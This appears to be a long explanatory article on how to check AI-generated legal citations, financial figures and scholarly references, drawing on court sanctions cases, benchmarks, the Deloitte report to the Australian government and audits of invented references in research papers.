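Courts decide disputes largely by looking at earlier decisions, so lawyers support most points of law with a citation. American citations follow a fixed form, such as *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc.*, 487 F. Supp. 2d 593 (E.D. Pa. 2007). This gives the names of the two sides, the volume of the Federal Supplement (a series of law reports), the page where the case begins, the court (a federal court in Pennsylvania) and the year. A language model can easily fill in this template with invented names and numbers. But anyone can look up the cited page, and opposing lawyers have a good reason to. If the case isn't there, a judge may write a public decision about it, so law has an unusually good record of AI errors.

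No lawyer knows every past case, as the French lawyer Damien Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). An invented case can therefore look just like a real one the reader hasn't come across, and the only way to tell them apart is to look the case up.

### What the count of court cases shows

Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them fake citations. It listed 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 206 that July (MPR News, 2025). The database's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and, according to the legal data company Vaquill, 2,184 on 10 October. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203 from later that month. In 933 of these, somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

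Charlotin includes cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, as well as some in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. An entry doesn't mean that the court punished a lawyer. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction.

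The database probably misses most errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons: many fake citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, where researchers can't easily find them. Charlotin also depends partly on people sending him cases. Nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-written material, so the count can't give an error rate. The count could rise because more people use AI, judges and opponents have become more suspicious, or more people report what they find.

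The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of confirmed or suspected AI hallucination cases in the UK, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, he attributes 64 per cent of them to people without a lawyer and 18 per cent to lawyers, but warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes.

A controlled test gives a better idea of how often models invent cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations were fake, compared with 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024 and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references in literature reviews, but this improvement may not carry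 over to law. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. If errors were independent, a brief with 15 citations from GPT-5.1 would have about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one fake.

### The duty to read

The first case of this kind to become well known was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), although Charlotin lists a few earlier ones, including one from Brazil. Two New York lawyers who were suing an airline for an injured client filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake judgment.

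Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who submits a document certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this rule requires lawyers to at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

The toy company Flycatcher sued a group of online sellers in New York for trademark infringement and other claims. Steven Feldman, a lawyer who worked alone, represented one of the sellers, Affable Avenue. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what he did in her opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

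In June 2025 Feldman filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Two days later Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of false citations and quotations. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up his subscription to a legal database, and he asked MacMull to check the corrected version for him. Feldman then falsely told MacMull that he had already informed the court, and MacMull informed it himself.

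Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His reply included a quotation attributed to the *Mata* judgment that actually came from an article about *Mata*. In August, while waiting for a hearing, he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case.

At the hearing, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and then put his first brief through three rounds of AI review. He thought the reviews had introduced the false citations, which he had mistaken for corrections. Failla did not believe this, but said that even if it were true, he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. Repeated AI reviews can miss the same errors, so Feldman still needed to open the cases. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the two main legal databases, at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go.

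To impose sanctions on her own initiative, Failla had to find that Feldman had acted in bad faith. It was enough that he was aware of a high probability of false citations and avoided finding out, even if he didn't know the cases were fake. Lawyers call this conscious avoidance. Failla concluded that he knew of the risk when he wrote the first brief, and she had warned him about it before he wrote the other two documents. Clifford's shipowner also avoided an inspection that might have confirmed his doubts.

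Failla then considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, whether he had harmed others, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected his errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. All five factors counted against him. On 5 February 2026 she entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. She stressed that she did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing, and said a major reason for such a severe sanction was that Feldman had persisted after repeated warnings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable could presumably now sue Feldman for malpractice.

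On 9 October 2026 Failla awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs for exposing the false citations, according to National Law Review (2026). The request was for $43,086.59, but she cut the fees by 10 per cent, mainly because Feldman had limited means. These figures imply about 73 hours of work at $575 an hour. If Feldman had spent five minutes looking up each of his 60 citations, he would have found the invented cases in five hours, though reading the real ones would have taken longer.

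The English High Court dealt with the same problem in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Failla concentrated on the lawyer who signed the documents. According to Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the English court also emphasised individual responsibility, but called for leadership, training and regulation across the profession as well.

False citations have continued to reach the English courts. In late 2026 a senior crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. So a rule against using chatbots for research might not have prevented the error.

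### Four checks, in order

A lawyer can check a citation in four steps, and she should not use a citation that fails any of them. The first two take a few minutes, and if the citation fails either one, she can skip the others, which take longer.

| Check | How to do it | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the volume and page, and compare the names, court and year | The quotation may be invented |
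| The quotation is in it | Search the judgment for the exact words | The words may not be the court's own view |
| The holding supports the claim | Read what the court had to decide and what it decided | A later court may have overturned it |
| It is still good law | Look it up in a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case | The rule may come from another case that is no longer good law |

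The citation numbers matter in the first check because different cases can have similar names. Feldman's August brief cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49. To show that the case existed, he sent Failla a search result for a case with almost the same name, but that case had different numbers and concerned credit reports, which were irrelevant to his argument. The page he had cited is from a criminal appeal.

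The third check is whether the AI system has reported the holding correctly. The holding is what the court decided on the legal question before it. A judgment also contains facts, each side's arguments and summaries of other cases, and an AI system can mistake any of these for the holding.

*Bragg v. Linden Research* shows how this happens. Linden ran Second Life, an online virtual world. In a test, an AI tool from Westlaw stated that the court in *Bragg* had recognised participants' full intellectual property protection for digital content that they created or owned in the game. A lawyer would check this as follows:

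1. She looks up 487 F. Supp. 2d 593 and finds the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc.* (2007). The names, court and year match, so the case exists.
2. She searches the judgment for "participants' full intellectual property protection" and finds those words on page 595.
3. She reads the whole sentence, which says that *Linden announced* that it would recognise this protection. The court was describing what the defendant had done. The dispute in front of it was partly about whether Bragg, a lawyer who played the game, could avoid arbitration, as Law Journal Newsletters (2007) explains. The court did not hold what the AI tool said it had, so the citation fails.

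She can stop there, because *Bragg* can't support a rule it never laid down, even if no later court has criticised the decision. If *Bragg* had laid down the rule, she would still need to check whether the decision has authority in her court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable, because support also depends on factors like the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case.

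The fourth check can mislead a lawyer who looks up only the cited case. In the same test, another answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a positive citator symbol and which no court had overturned. But the answer relied on its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion decision that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. To discover this, the lawyer would have had to look up *Casey* as well.

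AI systems can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 passages, many with errors. The best, GPT-5 with search tools, found 84 per cent of the errors overall but only 53 per cent of wrong page references. Judging from its scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That is tolerable if a person looks up each flagged case, but a lawyer who saw mostly false alarms might start ignoring the warnings.

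Models also tend to pick a holding even when none fits. Demir gave ten models 5,314 extracts from US judgments, each citing a case whose holding he had removed. The models had to choose the missing holding from a list or answer that none was right. When none was right, as in 1,670 of the extracts, the six ordinary language models chose one between 38 and 86 per cent of the time. The other four models were designed to return probabilities instead of text. The most cautious of these chose a holding 30 per cent of the time when none was right, but it also rejected 26 per cent of the lists that contained the right one. The six language models were mostly small and used little reasoning, so leading systems may do better.

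A brief can pass all four checks and still be bad. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Like AI medical advice that omits a critical test, such a brief contains no false statements. Hicks says only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will catch these mistakes.

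### How often specialist tools go wrong

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search their own collections of cases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024) put 202 legal questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024, and the errors about *Bragg* and *Casey* both come from that test. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading answers to about 17 per cent of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to 33 per cent. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so most of these errors were not invented cases.

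A tool could also have a low error rate because it answers less. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent of the questions, compared with 18 per cent for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which left more room for mistakes and gave the reader more to check. The researchers also noticed that it sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case, so in an answer full of references, a sentence without one may need the most attention.

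The tools' error rates remained high on general legal research, including questions from bar exams, and the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, so unusual questions don't explain these errors. Later tests don't show how much these products have improved. In 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three specialist tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on legal research questions. The AI systems were more accurate, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Legal Technology's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the companies behind Lexis and Westlaw did not take part.

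Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests general models that can search case law and the web. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, earned 91 per cent of the available points, but only 55 per cent of its answers contained everything the lawyers who wrote the questions considered essential. All the models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities. A lawyer can use such answers as a good first draft, but about half will lack something important.

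Courts don't accept a tool's reputation as an excuse. Vaquill describes a 2026 appeal, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court said the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

### What people without a lawyer can do

People who represent themselves have a lot to gain from AI, but they are the least able to check it. Liu and colleagues note that they lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. These litigants can also misuse real cases. In a ruling published by New York Courts, a party had cited a case to show that courts excuse people without lawyers who misunderstand local procedure, but all the parties in that case were companies.

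Suppose Ruth sues an American landlord for her deposit without a lawyer, and an AI system drafts her argument with six citations. She can use Citation Lookup, a free tool on the website CourtListener, to see whether each case exists. If she pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first citation, so she enters them one at a time. The tool finds the right case for four citations but nothing for the other two. CourtListener doesn't have every case, so she also looks for those two on Google Scholar and asks whether a nearby law library offers free access to Westlaw or Lexis.

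If she still can't find the two cases, she should delete them and any statements of law that depended on them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, another ruling that Vaquill describes, a court rejected a correction that removed the fake cases but kept the rules attributed to them.

Ruth then reads the other four cases and writes down who was suing whom, what the court had to decide and who won. One turns out to concern shops rather than homes, so she removes it too. She uses a citator at the library to check whether the remaining three are still good law, because Free Law Project, the charity behind CourtListener, is still building a free one. She may still misread a judgment, so a court help desk or legal clinic could look over the three cases, which is much easier than looking over all six.

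If she finds a false citation after filing, she should tell the court and the landlord straight away. Vaquill quotes an appeals court that told lawyers to do this, and several courts have said they would have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more open.

### Errors in judges' own orders

According to Demir, the documented cases include judges' orders. Such orders seem rare. Vaquill found only about 20 US entries in Charlotin's database that name neither a lawyer nor a self-represented person, and those involve experts and prosecutors as well as judges. A few other entries name both a lawyer and a judge.

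An error in a court order might come from a judge or an assistant who used AI to draft it, or from one of the parties. American lawyers often write a proposed order for the judge to sign, and *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* mentions false citations in such drafts. If the judge signs one without looking up its citations, any false ones become part of a court decision.

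A false citation in a judge's order is more serious than one in a brief. The other side and the judge can both catch an error in a brief before it affects the result, but an order takes effect when the judge signs it. The losing side should therefore check the order's citations as carefully as it would check an opponent's, and ask the judge to correct any errors or raise them on appeal.

A court order that supports a rule with a nonexistent case can also mislead lawyers who later cite the order. A lawyer who checks the order will find that it exists, that her quotation from it is accurate and that the judge did apply the rule. A citator may show nothing wrong either. She would discover the problem only by looking up the case that the judge cited.

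## How can financial claims be checked?

Many financial claims are numbers that anyone can look up and recalculate. Listed companies publish their accounts, and US ones file theirs with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose website is free to search. However, financial figures go out of date quickly. Companies also restate past years' figures after correcting an error or changing how they count something, so two genuine filings can give different revenues for the same year. Nobody can verify a forecast until the period it covers is over.

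### Facts, calculations, interpretations and predictions

An AI answer about a company often mixes four kinds of claim, which need different checks. The company in these examples, Brackwell, is invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | Brackwell's revenue was £600 million in the half-year | Find the figure in the company's filing |
| Calculation | Revenue grew by 20 per cent | Check the figures that went into it, then recalculate |
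| Interpretation | Brackwell is growing strongly | Look for evidence against it in the rest of the accounts and in rivals' results |
| Prediction | Revenue will grow by 15 per cent next year | Examine the assumptions and the forecaster's record, and compare it with the result later |

Recalculating the figures can't settle how a question should be interpreted. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), which tests AI on the work of junior financial analysts, asked whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The answer depended on the share of premium income Centene had spent on medical care. The AI calculated this ratio for each year and answered that some of Centene's local plans owed rebates but the company as a whole did not. It lost marks because the expected answer was that Centene owed none. Both answers use the same ratios, so a reader has to decide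 which one fits the question.

A reader can check who made a prediction and when, even before anyone can check whether it came true. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked AI systems for the low end of a revenue forecast that the software company Domo had given by 11 March 2021. The right answer was $56.5 million, but a common error was $60 million, which came from a later announcement.

### Where AI systems go wrong with company accounts

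Kim and Huang, who work for Daloopa, asked late-2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer. With access to Daloopa's database of company accounts, the best system answered 90.8 per cent correctly. With web search alone, systems scored between 19.8 and 70.8 per cent. Of the best system's 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period. One question was about the year to March 2023. The database labelled that year 2022, so the AI fetched the figure labelled 2023, which was real and for the right company but covered the following year.

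More recent models also attach real numbers to the wrong thing. *NumTrace* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on questions about US filings. Depending on the system, 67.5 to 81.8 per cent of failing claims used a real number that belonged to a different company, item, period, unit or scope. A reader who only searched the filing for the number would have missed these errors.

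Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, sorted 190 wrong answers from AI agents by their earliest cause.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported source | 76.3% | The AI used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the US had fallen by 8.9 per cent, when it had risen by 65.6 per cent |
| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 16.8% | The AI called 43.3 per cent of Apple's lease obligations the majority |
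| Figures that are not comparable | 4.2% | The AI divided the revenue of one part of Caterpillar by the wrong total |
| Wrong period | 1.6% | The AI compared Walmart's 2025 figure with Tesla's 2024 figure |
| Arithmetic or sign | 1.1% | The AI calculated a $6 million fall in Citibank's pension expense and reported a rise |

A language model did the sorting and nobody checked it, so the shares are approximate. Wrong periods are much rarer here than in Kim and Huang's test, probably in part because the AI was not told how Daloopa's database labelled years. Only two of the 190 wrong answers came from arithmetic or sign errors, so recalculating alone would have caught few of them. A reader also has to check the figures used in the calculation.

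AI systems calculate financial measures more accurately when the question defines them. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, asked models to fill in tables of financial measures from Chinese companies' accounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 70.7 per cent of the tables right when the question included the formulas and 38.2 per cent when it did not. A table counted as right only if every figure was correct, and the tables had nearly eight figures on average. Still, the gap suggests that someone who asks for "free cash flow" should say how to calculate it.

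Accuracy also falls when a question covers several documents. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on SEC filings. Accuracy was 18.6 per cent lower on questions that followed a company over several years, and 14.35 per cent lower on questions that compared companies, than on questions about a single document. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score in Vals AI's test in June 2026, at 58 per cent. The leading models scored above 70 per cent on summarising accounts and simple calculations, but no AI model scored more than 23 per cent on building financial models. Stronger models have come out since then.

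A low error rate can still leave many documents with an error. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) examined 1,440 AI-written memos containing 77,272 claims, an average of about 54 per memo. Only 1.17 to 1.77 per cent of the claims were refuted, but 37 to 41 per cent of the memos contained at least one refuted claim, with nothing to show readers which claims were wrong.

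### Personal finance questions

In September 2025 the UK consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall ratings ranged from 55 per cent for Meta AI to 71 per cent for Perplexity. These percentages don't measure the share of answers that were correct.

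Which? asked AI chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account. The allowance was actually £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in too much. When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the free government service alongside companies that charge for this.

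Which? later asked five chatbots 15 questions about personal finance only. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviewed Josh Wilson, who ran the test. Accuracy ratings ranged from 58 to 67 per cent. The chatbots did well on general questions, such as how much the state pension is worth, but when Wilson asked for the best savings rates, some recommended accounts that did not exist. He also asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited US websites. UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a UK customer who relied on this answer could fail to declare an illness. The AI companies said they got different answers when they repeated the questions.

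Advice can also be unsuitable even when every statement in it is true. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that AI investment advice mostly followed clients' stated risk tolerance and largely ignored their age, income, timeline and need for ready cash. A client who says they like risk but needs the money for a house next year could receive a portfolio that is too risky for that purchase. Checking every number wouldn't reveal this. The client would have to ask whether the advice would change if they needed the money sooner.

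### Tracing a figure

A reader can check a financial figure in four steps:

1. Find the figure in the company's filing or an official table, rather than in a news article or another AI answer. If a later filing gives a different figure for the same period, find out why.
2. Match the company, period, currency, units and accounting definition. If the table is in thousands, for instance, 4,200 means 4.2 million. "Profit" may mean profit before or after tax, and accounts may cover a parent company alone or the whole group.
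3. Recalculate any growth rate or ratio from the matched figures, and check whether it went up or down.
4. Confirm tax rates and contribution limits with the tax authority, for the right country and tax year.

How many figures deserve this treatment depends on what a mistake would cost.

Suppose Ruth is thinking of buying shares in Brackwell, whose financial year begins in April. She asks an AI system how fast revenue grew in the second quarter, from July to September. It replies that revenue grew by 20 per cent, from £500 million to £600 million, and links to the company's latest report. She opens the report and finds both figures. The arithmetic is also right:

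(600 − 500) / 500 = 20%

Then Ruth reads the heading above the figures, "six months ended 30 September", and sees that the AI has used totals for April to September. Many companies report running totals like these during the year, so a reader has to subtract the earlier months to get a single quarter. Ruth finds the first-quarter figures in an earlier report and subtracts them.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
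|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, as reported | £500m | £600m | +20% |
| First quarter, as reported | £220m | £330m | +50% |
| Second quarter, by subtraction | £280m | £270m | −3.6% |

Revenue fell in the quarter she had asked about. The AI's figure of 20 per cent described the half-year, and would have been correct if the AI had said so. Finding the numbers in the report and repeating the calculation did not reveal the mistake. A second AI system given only the two numbers would also have confirmed the figure.

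Tong and colleagues describe a similar calculation for the latest twelve months, which adds this year's total so far to last year's full total and subtracts last year's total to the same date. If Brackwell's revenue was £1,100 million last year, its revenue for the latest twelve months was 600 + 1,100 − 500 = £1,200 million.

Software can do some of this matching. Guan and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to identify the figures in an answer, then applies fixed rules to check their source, period, units and formula. When it could compare answers with data companies had filed in a standard electronic format, it accepted only one wrong answer in 596 decisions. On more complicated questions, only 76.7 per cent of the answers it accepted were right, though this was better than the 56.4 per cent for a language model acting as judge. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*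 (2026) tests whether models can find 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, and similarly reports that they do worse when the errors involve complex financial logic.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The best-known AI failure at an accounting firm involved references and quotations. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

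Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed multiple errors in the published report and suspected AI. The *Australian Financial Review* then found more, according to emails that DEWR later released. Deloitte had attributed a quotation to two numbered paragraphs of a court order in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about welfare debts. Anyone who opened the order could have seen that it contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte had also misspelled the judge's name and given the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

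Before publication, on 1 July, a department official sent Deloitte a list of formatting issues that included several broken links. Most had a stray space in the address, but three led to missing pages. A broken link may be only a typing error, so the checker has to look for the source to find out whether it exists.

After the newspaper asked questions, the department told Deloitte to check every reference. The released documents include a list that marks some sources as accurate and others as impossible to find. One missing source was a 2012 article by Carolyn Adams about the social security system. The list gives Deloitte's reference as a 2014 article by Adams about the structure of the information commissioner's office. Replacing an invented source with a real one corrects the report only if the new source supports the same claim.

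The department published a corrected version on 3 October. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces the newspaper's account, says this version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The department told CFO Dive that the substance of the review had not changed. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The October version needed more corrections, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the page that hosts the report, records another update on 3 February 2026.

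### What regulators expect of firms

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In June 2024, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology (Regulatory Notice 24-09). Those rules require firms to supervise their business and to keep their communications with customers fair and not misleading.

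The European Securities and Markets Authority took a similar position in a May 2024 public statement, which said that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It also expects firms to control how staff use outside tools such as ChatGPT, with or without management's approval. Neither document requires firms to trace every figure to a filing, so firms have to decide which checks will meet these general duties. Both date from 2024, so a firm should look for newer guidance before relying on them.

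The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has examined AI in personal finance in its Mills Review. Wilson told Rowe that the regulator wants the power to regulate these uses of AI. He wants the regulator to say where a chatbot's general guidance becomes financial advice, and whether people who lose money by following a chatbot can claim compensation.

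## How can scholarly claims be checked?

Invented references like the ones in Deloitte's report also turn up in peer-reviewed papers. A reference gives the authors, title, journal and year of an earlier work, so anyone can look it up, and software can look up millions. Researchers therefore know quite a lot about how often scholars cite works that don't exist. They know less about how often a real work doesn't support the claim it is cited for, which is harder to check and probably more common.

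### Counting invented references

A search may miss a real work because it is an old book or an article in a small foreign-language journal, or because the reference contains a typing error. Researchers who count invented references need a way to exclude such cases.

GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, scanned papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its software flagged references it couldn't find online, and a person then reviewed them. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, say they ignored spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors a person might make. In one of their examples, misspelling the title of "Deep learning" by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as "Deep leaning" is an ordinary mistake, but they count a version by "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in "Science & Nature" as invented.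 Some of their cases are less clear. One reference is to a real paper but leaves out two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference, errors that a careless person could also have made.

Without human review, counts of fabrications would be far too high. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspected fabrications.

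Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led two larger audits. In the first, which covered medical papers, his team counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of four databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The second covered science and engineering, and two experts who reviewed 400 of the references it flagged confirmed that 86 per cent were invented, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

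Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the share of unmatched references due to AI without judging each reference individually. They measured the percentage of references that matched no known title before language models came into wide use, when the failures were presumably ordinary errors, and subtracted it from the percentage in later papers. If 1 per cent of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4 per cent had none in 2025, they would attribute 0.4 percentage points to AI.

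The table shows what these audits found, along with one of language-technology conferences by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*.

| Papers examined | Invented references |
|---|---|
| 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | 100, in just over 50 papers |
| All papers at three language-technology conferences, 2024 and 2025 | At least one in each of nearly 300 papers |
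| 2.5 million medical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046, in 2,810 papers |
| 500,000 science and engineering papers, January 2023 to March 2026 | 1,135, in 619 papers |
| 2.5 million papers in four archives, 2020 to 2025 | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone |

GPTZero also found more than 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference.

Fabricated references are still rare but becoming more common. Topaz's team found them in one in 2,828 medical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

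The audits' estimates differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz's figures imply that about 0.013 per cent of references in medical papers were invented in late 2025, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27 per cent for much the same archive in August 2025. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, a number that a large medical database gives each article. The audit therefore probably missed many invented references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if ordinary errors had also become more common.

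Invented references are increasing even though, as Queen and Zou found, recent models rarely produce them. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, Topaz thinks the likely reason is that more people use language models, including older ones. New models can also still invent references if the task is hard enough. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference 35 per cent of the time. The test was harsh because 50 of the passages had originally carried an invented reference, so a suitable paper may not have existed. Even when models named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they got the author list wrong almost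 half the time, typically by adding invented co-authors after the correct first author.

### How an invented reference survives and spreads

Reviewers mostly assess a paper's argument and methods, and few have time to look up every reference. Suppose a paper has 60 references, one of them invented, and each of three reviewers looks up five at random. The chance that all three miss it is (55/60)³, or about 77 per cent. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of nonexistent references get past the moderators of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, where 85 per cent of those references remained.

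A reviewer who does look up a reference may still miss the problem. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 cases by type. About a third had a link or identifier that led to a different, real paper, so someone who clicked without comparing the titles would have thought the reference was fine. Others combined real authors with a title they never wrote. Most of the affected papers contained only one or two invented references, so reviewers had little else to make them suspicious.

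After a paper with an invented reference is published, other authors may copy the reference without trying to open the work. Google Scholar then lists the work because papers cite it, so a search for the title returns a result. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. In their own audit, they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing it, so an invented one could pass once enough papers had copied it. To avoid this, a reader has to open the work itself.

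Ansari suggests that AI models also spread invented references by learning them from earlier papers. His example is a false reference that appears in a NeurIPS paper and an earlier preprint. But both are called "NFL-BA" and describe the same kind of method, so the preprint is probably an earlier version of the paper, and its authors may have kept their own mistake. Topaz and colleagues also found that models rarely reproduced invented references already in print and usually made up new ones.

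Publishers can be slow to correct even a reference they know is false. A pharmaceutical paper from November 2025 cited a *Nature* article that its supposed author, a cofounder of the retraction-tracking website Retraction Watch, never wrote. The journal still hadn't updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Medical researchers may rely on such papers when they combine evidence from many studies in systematic reviews, which inform treatment. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that some invented references have already reached these reviews.

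### Rules and penalties

According to Stoyanov and Ilieva, publication guidance generally makes human authors responsible for the whole text, requires them to disclose substantial use of AI, and does not allow an AI system to be an author. An author is therefore responsible for an invented reference even if a chatbot produced it.

ACL, the main association for research on language technology, requires authors to confirm for themselves that every source exists and is relevant. For its 2026 conference, it rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged references in them and human experts confirmed that those references did not exist. The rule applies whether a person or a language model invented the reference, so nobody had to prove that the authors had used AI.

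NeurIPS and ICLR treat invented references as grounds for rejecting a paper. According to The Decoder, arXiv has threatened to ban authors for one year if they post unchecked AI output. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a researcher in South Korea received a three-year publication ban after errors were found in 17 of a paper's roughly 40 references.

Editors can break the rules too. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its journals after they could not explain its false references.

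Most authors have faced no visible consequence. When Topaz's team did the medical audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. In science and engineering, they had retracted two of 619. Topaz says editors should treat a paper with one untraceable reference differently from a paper with five or more. One invented reference in a list of background reading may not affect a paper's conclusions, but it shows that the authors never opened at least one of the works they cited, which is a good reason to check the rest.

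### When a real source does not support the claim

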